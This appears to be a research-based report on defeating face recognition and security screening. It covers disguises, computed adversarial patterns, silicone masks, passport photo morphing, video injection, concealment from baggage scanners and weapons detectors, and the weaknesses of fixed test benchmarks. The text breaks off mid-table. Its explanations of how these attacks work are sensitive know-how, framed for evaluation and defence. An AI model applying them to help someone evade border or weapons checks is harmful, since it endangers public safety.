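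Researchers later turned disguise into a public competition. *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of 11,157 internet pictures of 1,000 people, mostly celebrities, with disguises ranging from deliberate costumes to ordinary sunglasses. The collection also included "impersonators", both deliberate imitators and people who simply looked alike. *Disguised Faces in the Wild 2019* (Singh, Chawla and colleagues) repeated the exercise with new pictures of 600 people.

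| Genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% | Best entry, 2018 | Best result, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or altered faces | 80.6% | 98.9% |
| Undisguised faces, with a threshold that keeps out impersonators | 57.6% | 74.4% |

For the second row, the organisers set the threshold so that only one impersonator comparison in a thousand would pass, then counted how many undisguised people the software still accepted as themselves. In 2019, even the best software, one of the organisers' own reference models, would have turned away about a quarter of them. That figure is rough because one in a thousand of the 2019 impersonator pairs is only seven pairs.

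This seems to contradict the FAÇADE results, in which impersonation was the weaker attack. Much of the difference comes from how the impersonators were found. The FAÇADE researchers gave each volunteer the most similar of only 33 faces to imitate, while the competition's organisers could search the whole internet for lookalikes. An impersonator's chances therefore depend heavily on how widely they can search for someone who looks like them, for example when buying or borrowing a passport. The FAÇADE network's threshold was also based on comparisons between ordinary strangers, while the competition's was based on comparisons with lookalikes, which pushed it much higher.

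The improvement on hidden faces is evidence that software got better at recognizing them, although the two years used different pictures. A current product may therefore miss far fewer evaders than the network that failed on the FAÇADE pairs, a 2016 design. Celebrity photos are still an easy test, since most of the people in them weren't trying to hide.

### A design study with 120 ideas

Most research on disguise starts with what is known to confuse software, but for *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026), Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues asked six product designers how they would avoid being recognised. The researchers merged the designers' 120 ideas into 50 and tried them on themselves, and 19 worked. Disguises that hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose tended to succeed, while most make-up failed, as did masks that covered only the mouth and chin.

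The team used the 19 to make seven disguises that people could wear comfortably: three patterned snoods (fabric tubes pulled up over the face), a pair of dusty safety goggles, glasses that shone light at the camera, and two hats that shone light on the wearer's face. The original glasses used ultraviolet light and worked very well, but they were bulky and trailed wires. The neater version used visible light and was much less effective.

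In a first trial, 14 people walked through a hall, a corridor and a mock passport gate. At the gate, both recognition models identified everyone who wore no disguise, and both were right more than 70% of the time for seven of the ten disguise conditions (three disguises had lights and were counted twice, once with the lights on and once with them off). In the hall and corridor, where the cameras pointed down and the corridor's light was uneven, accuracy fell sharply and few disguised walkers were recognised more than 70% of the time. Disguises and camera positions therefore have to be judged together, because results from a gate will overstate how accurate a street camera is.

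The main trial used only the gate, with 39 people of different ethnicities. The table shows the percentage of the 22 white participants whom the software identified correctly, so each person accounts for about 4.5 percentage points.

| Disguise | Best 2023 set-up, 39 people on file | One 2024 set-up, 39 people on file | Same 2024 set-up, about 3,000 on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
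| Snood with lines | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Goggles | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat with white light | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Hat with coloured light | 68% | 57% | 65% |
| Glasses with light | 59% | 55% | 57% |

The first column gives the older software's best result against each disguise, with the set-up chosen afterwards, so it overstates how well that software performs. Even so, the newer software was far better at recognising people in snoods, though most of that gain disappeared when the researchers added thousands of strangers to the database. A glimpse of the eyes may be enough to pick the right person from 39 candidates, but among 3,000 somebody else is likely to have similar eyes. A supplier's demonstration on a small database of staff is therefore very little evidence that its software can recognise disguised people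 on a watchlist of thousands.

Skin colour mattered here as well. In the last column's test, the hat with white light left 24% of white participants recognisable, compared with 75% of Black participants. Without a disguise, 88% of Black participants were recognisable. The test included only eight Black participants, so the percentages for them are very uncertain.

Petrelli and colleagues used only open-source software because they had promised participants that images of their faces would stay on local machines. For comparison, they cite a 2022 British police trial in which a commercial system recognised 89% of undisguised volunteers walking down London streets. If that rate holds elsewhere, a wanted person wearing no disguise has roughly a one in nine chance of passing such a camera unrecognised.

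### Silicone masks

A realistic silicone mask covers the head and neck and moves with the wearer's face, so it can change a person's apparent age, sex or race. A mask of an invented person is enough to evade recognition, but impersonating someone requires a mask of that particular person, which takes more skill and good pictures of the victim.

In the best-known airport case, a man in his early twenties boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver in October 2010 disguised as an elderly white man, with a mask, cap and glasses. According to a Canadian border agency alert that CNN obtained, he was believed to have swapped boarding passes with an American passenger in his fifties and shown a frequent-flyer card as identification. People on board noticed his young-looking hands. During the flight he went into the washroom and came out without the mask. Border officers met him in Vancouver,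 where he asked for asylum.

The mask fooled people, and nothing in the account suggests that it had to fool face recognition. If staff never compared him with a passport photo, the mask didn't need to closely resemble the American either. The case came to light only because he took the mask off, so it can't be used to estimate how many others have kept theirs on. It does show that a mask can pass a brief look from airline staff and still fail when people sit near the wearer for hours.

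### Patterns computed to mislead software

A mask or a wig hides the features that identify a face, while a computed pattern leaves most of the face visible and is meant to disrupt the software's calculation. Computed patterns became well known in 2016 through the patterned glasses mentioned earlier, which Sharif and colleagues tested under controlled conditions, with the camera and the wearer in fixed positions.

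The designer of a face pattern meant to prevent recognition starts with a face recognition model they can run themselves. They place a pattern on photos of a face, use the model to score how similar the result is to an ordinary photo of the same person, and alter the pattern to lower the score. A computer repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times. For impersonation, the pattern is altered to raise the similarity to a chosen victim instead.

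In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used this method to design face paint. They limited the patterns to stripes and chevrons that a person could apply in five to ten minutes, and required one pattern to work for everybody. They tested the paint on ten recognition models, first in computer-generated pictures of painted faces and then in 1,120 photos of 20 real people, taken in five poses and at two distances.

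The strongest pattern cut the models' average accuracy to 26% in the generated pictures, but only from 99.5% to 80% on real faces. A random pattern cut it to 95% on real faces, so roughly a quarter of the loss there came from simply having paint on the face. The 80% is an average across models whose accuracy ranged from 49% for one of the weaker ones to 97% for the most resistant. An attacker who doesn't know which software a camera runs can't tell which of these results to expect.

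Several participants also reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a strict threshold, so a small drop in similarity would be enough to prevent a match. Their reasoning is sound, but the reports are anecdotal.

Only one of the recent pattern studies tested a commercial camera in person. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed a pattern on a phone that the attacker held near their mouth. The camera failed to recognise the attacker in 48% or 56% of trials, depending on the version, compared with 24% to 28% for patterns from earlier research shown the same way. A blank screen or a random pattern didn't stop recognition, which suggests that the pattern mattered and not just the covered mouth. But only five people took part, each with patterns made for their own face, and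 repeated trials on so few people give little evidence of how the attack would work for anyone else. The team didn't test defences that a manufacturer might add. It informed the camera's maker of the results.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) made a printed forehead patch and filmed ten people wearing it as they walked towards a camera. The model they had used to design the patch misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of video frames. A second model, which they had not used in the design, did so in 92% to 99%.

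Those percentages are per frame, and a camera captures many frames of each passer-by. If a model misidentifies the wearer in 65% of frames and the frames are independent, the probability that it never identifies the right person in ten frames is 0.65 to the power of ten, or about 1.3%. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 65%. At 96% per frame, the same calculation gives 66%. A system's owner can use these repeated chances by raising an alert on the best frame instead of taking a majority vote, but this also produces more false alerts, because each extra frame is another chance to match an innocent person.

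### Why a pattern can work on a model it wasn't made for

Kaznacheev and colleagues needed about 10,000 scored comparisons to make an effective patch. Nobody could run that many at an airport gate, so the attacker has to develop the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also works on the gate's system, which researchers call transfer.

A pattern designed against one face recognition model can also work on another because different models rely on some of the same features. Each model has to distinguish people despite changes in light and expression, and many learn to do this from overlapping collections of photos. To lower the similarity score in both models, a pattern has to disturb the features they share rather than exploit a quirk of one model. Leonenkova and colleagues tried to avoid such quirks by designing each pattern against three models at once.

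Evasion should transfer between models more easily than impersonation, for much the same reason that people find evasion easier. An evader's pattern only has to move the wearer's template away from the stored one, and it can do that in many directions. An impersonator's pattern has to move it towards the target person's template, which two models may place in quite different positions.

Even for evasion, results vary widely. In simulations by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, one chevron pattern designed on an older, simpler model cut a modern model's accuracy to 36%. A pattern designed on the modern model itself cut it to 47%, and one designed on a third model left it at 79%. An attacker with several free models can make several patterns, but can't know which works best without trying them on the target.

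Some apparent transfer may have nothing to do with the computed pattern. As a control, Kaznacheev and colleagues digitally pasted a piece of a stranger's forehead over the same area. This defeated the second model in 68% of cases in one set of photos, compared with 86% for the computed patch. It defeated the first model in only 6% of cases. The second model was evidently easy to defeat by changing the forehead in almost any way, so the figure of 92% to 99% on video is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Testers should always include a plain covering of the same size and position, or they may attribute to the computed pattern an effect that comes from covering the face.

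### Light, angle and distance

A computed pattern depends on the pixel values that reach the software, and filming a real face changes those values. Warm or dim light shifts the colours. Turning the head narrows the pattern on one side and may hide it on the other, and the curve of a cheek distorts a pattern designed flat. Designers can allow for this by testing each candidate under many simulated angles and lighting conditions and keeping one that does reasonably well in all of them. The resulting pattern is usually weaker than one designed for a single view.

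Cameras capture less detail when a face is farther away. The narrowest stripe that Borsukiewicz and colleagues allowed was a sixteenth of the picture's width, or 7 pixels in the 112-pixel face images that many models use. If the face is only 32 pixels wide in a street camera's picture, that stripe is 2 pixels wide and will largely blur into its neighbours. But a face that small is hard to recognise anyway, so distance can help the evader even though it spoils the pattern.

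The real-face tests cover only a small part of this range. Kaznacheev and colleagues had people move their heads no more than 15 degrees. They report nearly the same results indoors and outdoors, but their list of limitations describes the trial as indoor only, so the outdoor figures deserve little weight. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took all of each person's photos on one day in even light, which made them unusually alike. The paint clearly lowered the similarity scores, but often not below the threshold. The same paint might work better if the painted face were compared with a ten-year-old passport photo. The drop in success from simulation to real faces therefore shows that simulated success rates are unreliable, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what paint can achieve.

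### What each kind costs and who would notice

None of the studies of computed patterns tested whether a guard would notice the patterns. The entries in the fourth column of this table are therefore judgements, with two exceptions. Noyes and Jenkins tested natural changes of appearance on viewers, and the entry for the silicone mask is based on one case.

| Disguise | Cost and effort | Measured effect | Would a guard notice? | Tested on |
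|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hair, beard or make-up, for evasion | Low, some planning | Strangers' accuracy fell by 28 to 35 points; one network missed about half | Often not | Student viewers and a research network |
| Hat, sunglasses and surgical mask together | Very low | No matches | Yes, but it may look normal in the street | A commercial product of about 2013, in a laboratory |
| Snood or goggles | Low | 20% to 68% of white wearers still recognised, with 3,000 people on file | Yes indoors, less so in winter or on a building site | Open-source models |
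| Silicone mask | High, especially for a likeness | One man boarded a flight | Not at a glance, perhaps over hours | Staff at a working airport |
| Computed face paint | Paint, 5 to 10 minutes and a finished design | Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80% | At once, except among painted football supporters | Laboratory models |
| Pattern on a phone screen | A phone and a personal design | 48% to 56% of trials | At once | One commercial camera, in a demonstration |
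| Printed forehead patch | Paper and a finished design | 63% to 99% of video frames | At once | Two laboratory models |

The airport case is the only entry from a working checkpoint, and it tested people, not software. Two others involved commercial products, but under conditions the researchers controlled. No entry gives a disguise's success rate against a complete modern screening system with its own threshold, PAD and staff.

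On this evidence, computed patterns are a poor choice for most attackers. They are about as conspicuous as a scarf and sunglasses and generally achieve less. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that covering the face would usually be simpler and more effective. A pattern makes sense mainly where the system rejects covered faces but no person is watching, such as at an unattended office door. A rule requiring a clear view of the whole face, with no phone or sticker in front of it, would remove much of the opportunity in such places. An owner could test that rule with ordinary phones and stickers before testing it with computed patterns.

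Natural-looking evasion is harder to deal with, because a guard has nothing to ask the person to remove, and PAD may have no artefact to detect if someone has simply grown a beard and dyed their hair. The remaining defences are recent photos of each person on the watchlist and, where possible, staff who know them by sight, such as football stewards who have watched a banned supporter for years. A border agency looking for a stranger has to rely on the photos.

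## Altered passport photos, substituted video and hidden objects

A disguise has to fool both the camera and anyone standing near it. Some attackers avoid this problem by altering the stored photo that the gate will compare with their face, replacing the camera's picture with one of their own, or hiding the object the scanner is meant to detect.

### Why one photo can match two people

A morph is a document photo blended from two faces so that both people match it. One person uses the morph to apply for a passport and receives a genuine one, which the other then travels on without disguising their face.

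Many systems measure how similar two templates are by the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means identical and a value near 0 means unrelated. If a morph's template lay exactly halfway between those of two people whose similarity is s, its similarity to each of them would be

√((1 + s) / 2).

The morph's similarity to each face is 0.71 for two unrelated faces (s = 0) and 0.81 for two people who look somewhat alike (s = 0.3). A live picture never matches even an unaltered photo perfectly. If it scores 0.7 against an ordinary photo of the same person, it would score roughly 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.5, against the morph of two unrelated faces. A gate with a threshold of 0.4 would admit both people. These figures are invented, and real morphs don't fall exactly halfway, but the attack works because two faces can be far from each other while both are fairly close to the point between them.

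A threshold of 0.6 would stop this morph, but it would also stop honest travellers whose faces have changed since the photo. Naser Damer of the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD makes this point in Biometric Update's *Fraunhofer develops a system to address face morphing attacks in border control*. A passport lasts ten years, so the software has to accept some change in a face, and attackers use that tolerance to get a morph accepted.

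In May 2026 NIST researcher Mei Ngan showed that leading face recognition developers had greatly reduced their ordinary miss rates over seven years, while their systems' vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all (Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers the talk). NIST measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that both people match, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000. Ngan's result makes sense, because a morph contains features of both people, and a better matcher is better at finding them. NIST hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was more hopeful at the same workshop. She counts how many live pictures match each morph and how many different systems accept it, a method that ISO (2025) has standardised. Her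 early results suggest that the systems are improving, though the morphs are improving too.

People are also bad at spotting morphs. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained observers in one study accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as photos of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs beforehand improved the result by only 10%. The best morphs combine two people of the same sex and of similar age and race, and a border guard who knows neither of them sees only a reasonable likeness.

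### How a morph gets into a real passport

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) trace the weakness to applications that let people submit their own photos. The passport office can't know whether a photo was altered before it arrived, and an altered photo still looks like the applicant when an officer compares the two. Once the passport is issued, all its security features are genuine, so a gate that checks the chip for forgery won't detect a problem.

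Submitting photos on paper doesn't help, because printing and scanning a morph can remove the traces that detection software looks for. In Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, one detector that had recognised a set of digital morphs missed far more of them after they were printed and scanned. Most of the other detectors labelled nearly every scanned photo a morph, including the unaltered ones.

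The first known case of a morphed passport photo, in 2013, involved a forged document. German police found a British passport with a morph stuck over the original photo, according to the white paper *Facial morphing* (2019). Activists later applied with a morph and received an authentic German passport, which showed that forgery was unnecessary (Busch, *Face Image Morphing*, 2022).

The best-documented criminal cases are from Slovenia. Police at Ljubljana airport detected more than 40 morphs in the year to September 2021, according to Busch. Albanian citizens were buying Slovenian passports along with a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* gives the price as €15,000 to €30,000. It also describes a group of passengers on one flight who had all passed through eGates before an alert Polish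 border guard caught one of them.

Nobody knows how common morphs are, and the available counts differ. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that over 1,000 have been found at European borders. But when a European research project surveyed 20 agencies, about half had never found one and the rest had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. In a 2020 conference poll, 61% of respondents reported one to ten cases in five years, while 15% reported more than 500 (Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*). Cases may be concentrated in a few places, and several respondents may have counted the same ones. People, not software, found most of the morphs in the agency survey, so an agency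 that reports none may have missed them.

### What morph detectors achieve

A single-image detector checks only the suspect photo for traces of blending, such as odd texture around the eyes and nostrils. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with a trusted one, usually a live picture from the gate, for signs that they don't show quite the same person.

| NIST results | Suspect photo only | With a trusted second photo |
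|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Generally under 12% of morphs caught, at 1% false alarms | The best detector caught at least 84%, but at 10% false alarms |
| August 2025, best cases | Up to 100% caught from familiar morphing software at 1% false alarms, but well below 40% from unfamiliar software | 72% to 90% caught, across many kinds of morphing software |
| May 2026 | New kinds of morph remain a challenge | One leading detector caught about 72%, at 1% false alarms |

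The 2025 figures come from NIST's announcement of Ngan and Grother's guidelines. The drop from 100% to below 40% matters most against an adaptive adversary, who can choose the morphing software. Morphing tools are cheap and plentiful, and switching tools can take a detector from its best case to its worst. With a trusted photo, the result depends less on the tool, because the detector can compare identities instead of searching for one program's traces.

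Even the better kind of detector produces many false alarms for each morph it catches. Suppose a passport office handles 10,000 renewals a day, holds a trusted earlier photo of every applicant, and receives one morph a day. A detector that catches 72% of morphs with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 100 honest applicants a day, which is roughly 140 for each morph caught. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, which ranks current detectors, uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. That would cut the false alarms to 30 a day but let more morphs through. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards, so that no traveller has to wait while an agency learns how good its detector is.

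The second photo is also often unavailable until after the passport is issued. A first-time applicant may have no earlier photo on file, so the passport office has to rely on the weaker, single-image method. A border gate always has a live picture, but the passport's holder can choose a border without a detector.

### Taking the photo instead of checking it

If an official takes the photo with the applicant present, the applicant has no chance to alter it. The accuracy of morph detectors then doesn't matter for that application, even if new morphing programs appear. This is why Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out one of the most effective defences.

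Since May 2025, Germany has required passport photos to be taken at the passport office or sent digitally by a photographer, under a law that Biometric Update describes in *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. An attacker could still bribe a photographer or steal a studio's login, so Ngan and Grother advise authorities to vet photographers and have them send photos directly and securely. Unattended photo booths also need presentation attack detection (PAD), because an applicant could otherwise hold up a tablet displaying a morphed photo.

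Live capture doesn't remove morphs already in circulation. A ten-year passport issued just before a country adopts live capture stays valid for almost a decade. A border agency also has to accept passports from countries that still let applicants send photos by post, so it needs morph detectors even if its own country requires live capture. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with attended live capture, which would reduce false alarms. This is reasonable only if the gate also checks that the passport was issued after the country adopted attended live capture.

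### Feeding the system a picture

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and inserts pictures or video directly into the feed to the software that analyses them, as Biometric Update explains in *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. The attacker may use a phone or computer to present a file to the app as though it came from a camera, or may swap the pictures on their way to the server. The file could be a stolen recording of the victim or a deepfake, a synthetic video that imitates a real person.

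PAD tests don't cover this, because the tester holds artefacts up to a working camera. PAD may still help, since a deepfake can have flaws of its own and a recording can't respond to an unexpected instruction, but a good PAD result doesn't show how often it will. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), for example, require remote face checks to accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks in tests that follow the PAD standard. A service could meet that limit without ever having been tested against injected video.

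NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* therefore lists further defences against injection, including protected connections between device and server, authentication of the camera, and analysis of incoming files for signs of forgery. A protected connection stops an outsider from changing the picture in transit, but in an injection attack the attacker often owns the phone that sends it. An app can check whether the phone has been modified or is a program imitating a phone. Because the attacker controls the device that runs this check, it makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

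Signed capture is a stronger defense. The camera uses a built-in secret key to digitally sign each picture, and the server rejects pictures without a valid signature. The signature shows which device took the picture and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a live person was in front of the lens. An attacker who can no longer inject a deepfake could still display it on a screen and film it with a camera that signs its pictures. This is a presentation attack, which PAD is designed to detect.

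Few services can require signed capture yet. Experts cited in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* consider signed capture technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because so many webcams and phone cameras are unprotected. If a bank accepts unsigned pictures from customers with older devices, attackers can submit them too by claiming to own such a device.

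### Standards and numbers for injection

Europe has had a test method, the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, since November 2024. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years. It does not cover presentation attacks or the evaluation of cryptographic components, such as the chips that hold secret keys, so a product that relies on signed capture needs a separate examination of the signing.

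The international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a draft. Publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by a testing laboratory. The laboratory tests at different levels, based on points for factors such as time and expertise, so a pass means little unless the certificate states the level.

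Regulation is moving faster than the international standard. ETSI TS 119 461, a European technical specification for identity checks, already requires injection testing and documented evidence. Qualified trust service providers, the companies that EU law recognises as providers of electronic signatures and similar services, must meet its testing rules by the end of 2026 (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). In the United States, the fourth revision of NIST's guidelines added controls for injection and forged media, and Kantara's certification scheme now includes them (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*). The Department of Homeland Security is extending its own tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to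 deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

Figures on frequency are much weaker. The most prominent come from a market report for buyers of the products, by the trade publication Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence. Its figures are forecasts rather than counts: 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million by 2028, when services would run over 4 billion checks for them a year. Biometric Update's July article on the standards misreported those 4 billion checks as 4 billion attacks, a thirteenfold exaggeration. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one person can repeat a working method thousands of times by machine, while someone with a mask has to put it on and stand in front of a camera each time.

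### Objects in bags and under coats

A baggage scanner sends X-rays through a bag and measures how much reaches the other side. Most scanners use two X-ray energies, because materials absorb the two differently. They then colour the picture by material, typically orange for organic substances and blue for metal. Recognition software searches the picture for shapes and materials that resemble prohibited items and draws a box around each suspect region for the operator.

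An X-ray image combines everything in the beam's path, so a knife beneath a laptop appears as a slightly darker area within the laptop. Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement*, identified three things that make an item harder for operators to find: an unusual viewing angle, other objects lying over it, and a cluttered bag. Someone packing a bag can influence all three. Computed tomography (CT) scanners reduce the first two problems by combining views from many angles into a three-dimensional image that the operator can rotate.

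Concealment also makes items harder for software to detect. For *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected over 47,000 X-ray pictures and kept a separate group in which somebody had deliberately hidden the item. Detectors scored lowest on that group. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) showed that specially shaped metal objects placed near an item could make software miss it. The item still appears in the picture, so this works best where operators look only at what the software has marked.

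Many schools and stadiums use walk-through weapons detectors instead. These generate a weak electromagnetic field and measure how metal objects disturb it. An ordinary metal detector reacts to the amount of metal, so people have to empty their pockets. The newer machines use software to distinguish a gun from keys or a phone, so people can keep walking. Guns are relatively easy to detect because they contain a lot of dense metal. A knife contains less and may produce a signal similar to a harmless object's, so a setting that catches most knives will also stop many people with laptops or umbrellas.

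Evolv, a leading American supplier, is the best-known example of claims that went beyond the evidence. In 2022 the BBC reported on an unpublished test in which Evolv's scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths, but any rate in that range is serious for a school. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had made false claims about its scanner's ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC's complaint described a seven-inch knife that passed through a school's scanner in October 2022 and was later used in a stabbing. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but the order bars unsupported claims about detection and let some schools cancel their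 contracts.

Using a weapons detector on the public reveals little about how many weapons it misses. In a 2024 trial in the New York subway, police scanned 2,749 passengers with Evolv's machine, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The false-alarm rate was about 4%, but the number of missed weapons is unknown because nobody searched the passengers who set off no alarm.

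Some schools also run software that looks for guns in ordinary security video. It can only detect a gun that a camera can see, so someone can avoid detection until the last moment by keeping a weapon under a coat, without knowing anything about the software. In January 2025, such a system failed to detect the pistol used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville because the gun wasn't visible to a suitably placed camera. That October, a similar system at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed a student.

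### Where the effort goes next

*Facial morphing* describes how passport fraud changed as documents became harder to alter or copy. Criminals looked for the weakest remaining point and found it easier to obtain a real passport with a false photo than to forge one. Live capture of the photo prevents this, but a lookalike can still use a borrowed passport. Cameras that sign their video make substitution harder, so attackers return to masks and screens or pay a real person to take the check. Similarly, a better scanner at a school's front door gives an attacker more reason to try a side door.

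A stronger check therefore helps less than its test result suggests. Suppose a morph would get an impostor through 60% of the time and a lookalike's passport 30% of the time, at similar cost. A measure that stops every morph would only lower the impostor's best chance from 60% to 30%. The benefit will be larger if using a lookalike's passport costs more or needs an accomplice who is hard to find, because some attackers will give up.

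A new check can make the attackers' next route easier. Ngan and Grother note that a morph detector adds false alarms at a busy gate, and that an agency might make face comparison slightly less strict to compensate. More impostors with ordinary borrowed passports would then match. If that raised a lookalike's chance of matching from 30% to 40%, a third of the benefit from stopping morphs would disappear.

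## Why a result on a fixed test set misleads

A fixed test set is a collection of images that testers gather once and reuse unchanged to score systems. The score predicts performance in service only if real attacks resemble those in the set and occur in roughly the same proportions. An adaptive adversary can make the score misleading by using whichever attack type the system misses most, trying until something works, inventing a new type, or choosing a route that the images don't cover. Developers also make the score misleading when they fit their software to known attacks, which raises the score without making the software much better at catching other attacks.

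### The NIST test of 2023

Ngan and colleagues' test of presentation attack detection (PAD) software is a good example because they published separate results for each attack type. In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms. NIST ran them on its own computers against about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. Nearly all of these were still pictures, which NIST kept from the developers. Descriptions of every attack type were already public, so developers could have prepared for them.

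All 82 algorithms screened for impersonation, and 27 also had a separate function for evasion. The table gives the lowest missed-attack rate any algorithm achieved on each type of attack, with the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine pictures.

| Attack type | Looking for impersonation | Looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (name withheld) | 7% | 13% |
| 2 (name withheld) | not tested | 12% |
| 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
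| 4 (name withheld) | 13% | 62% |
| 5 (name withheld) | not tested | 0% |
| 6, protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| 7 (name withheld) | 1.2% | 14% |
| 8, printed photo or photo on a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| 8, zoomed in to hide the edges | 0.5% | 6% |
| 9 (name withheld) | not tested | 5.2% |

No single algorithm achieved all these results. Some developers' algorithms caught two or three types, but "none caught them all", Ngan said in NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?*

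Both figures for type 4 come from the same 619 pictures. Ngan and colleagues take differences like this as evidence that the two functions may target different attacks. A buyer who wants to catch evaders therefore can't rely on an impersonation score, even for the same kind of artefact.

A system that missed none of 207 silicone-mask pictures could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%. That estimate assumes the pictures are independent, which several pictures of one mask wouldn't be.

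Rankings depended on which error rate the testers fixed. When they fixed the missed-attack rate at 1%, an algorithm from the American company Aware came first on type 4 attacks, although it flagged 20% of honest people. When they fixed the false-alarm rate at 1%, the same algorithm missed every type 4 attack and tied for last. It had failed to process 3.5% of the genuine pictures, and NIST counts each failure as an alarm, so no threshold could bring its false alarms down to 1%.

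Ngan and colleagues named only the three attack types that several developers' software detected well. They had originally planned to withhold all nine names, partly to encourage software that works on unfamiliar attacks rather than software tuned to particular ones. They point out that real attackers don't advertise their methods. Keeping the poorly detected types anonymous also avoids telling attackers what to use. But a system's owner then can't judge whether type 4 is something a guard would notice at once.

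These results are nearly four years old, and current software may do much better. NIST doesn't seem to have published a second round. In April, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) still listed PAD among NIST's benchmarks, and Biometric Update later reported that NIST was suspending its face evaluations until September to update its computers and add new datasets. However, NIST's list of tracks open to regular repeat submissions covers face matching, morphs, image quality and age, but not PAD.

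### The same attack without its edges

In most of the photo attacks, the camera's image showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST also ran a version zoomed in so that neither was visible.

| Algorithm | Missed with edges visible | Missed when zoomed in |
|---|---|---|
| ID R&D (idrnd-001) | 0% | 0.5% |
| ID R&D (idrnd-000) | 0% | 1.1% |
| Idemia (idemia-011) | 0% | 2.8% |
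| Alice Biometrics (alice-001) | 0% | 22% |
| Cyberlink (cyberlink-002) | 1.6% | 60% |
| PXL Vision (pxl-001) | 37% | 19% |

Four algorithms had perfect scores on the wider pictures, so a buyer could not use those scores to choose between them. On the zoomed pictures, one of the four missed 44 times as many attacks as another. Ngan and colleagues report that errors rose for all algorithms, but their appendix includes several exceptions, such as PXL Vision's algorithm.

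The large increases probably occurred because some software had learned to look for frames and hands, which are reliable clues in many collections of photo attacks. In real use, the attacker decides how much of the frame the camera sees. A clue that the attacker can remove this easily raises the test score but gives little protection.

### The average and the worst type

A system that matched the best result on every impersonation type would have to combine at least four developers' algorithms, and its operator would have to know in advance which one to trust for each attack. Running four algorithms and stopping everyone flagged by any of them could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 4%.

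The next table weights the best miss rates by the number of pictures NIST had of each type, leaving out the zoomed photos.

| Attack type | Pictures | Best missed-attack rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 78.3 |
| 3 | 207 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 619 | 13% | 80.5 |
| 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 54.9 |
| 8 | 1,417 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 7,935 | 2.7% | 213.7 |

The pooled miss rate is 2.7%, but an attacker who always uses type 4 would go undetected 13% of the time. The pooled rate is low mainly because 58% of the pictures show type 7, which the best software detects well, and there is no evidence that 58% of real attackers would use type 7.

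If attackers use type i in a share pᵢ of their attempts, and the system misses a share mᵢ of that type, the overall miss rate is

p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ.

Testers set the proportions of attack types in a fixed test set, but attackers can change those proportions once the system is in use. That change alone can raise the overall miss rate as high as the rate for the type the system misses most often. If only half of the attackers switched to type 4 and the rest kept to NIST's proportions, the system would still miss about 8% of attacks.

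Real algorithms show the same gap. These figures apply the same weights to results at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| System, looking for impersonation | Pooled | Worst type |
|---|---|---|
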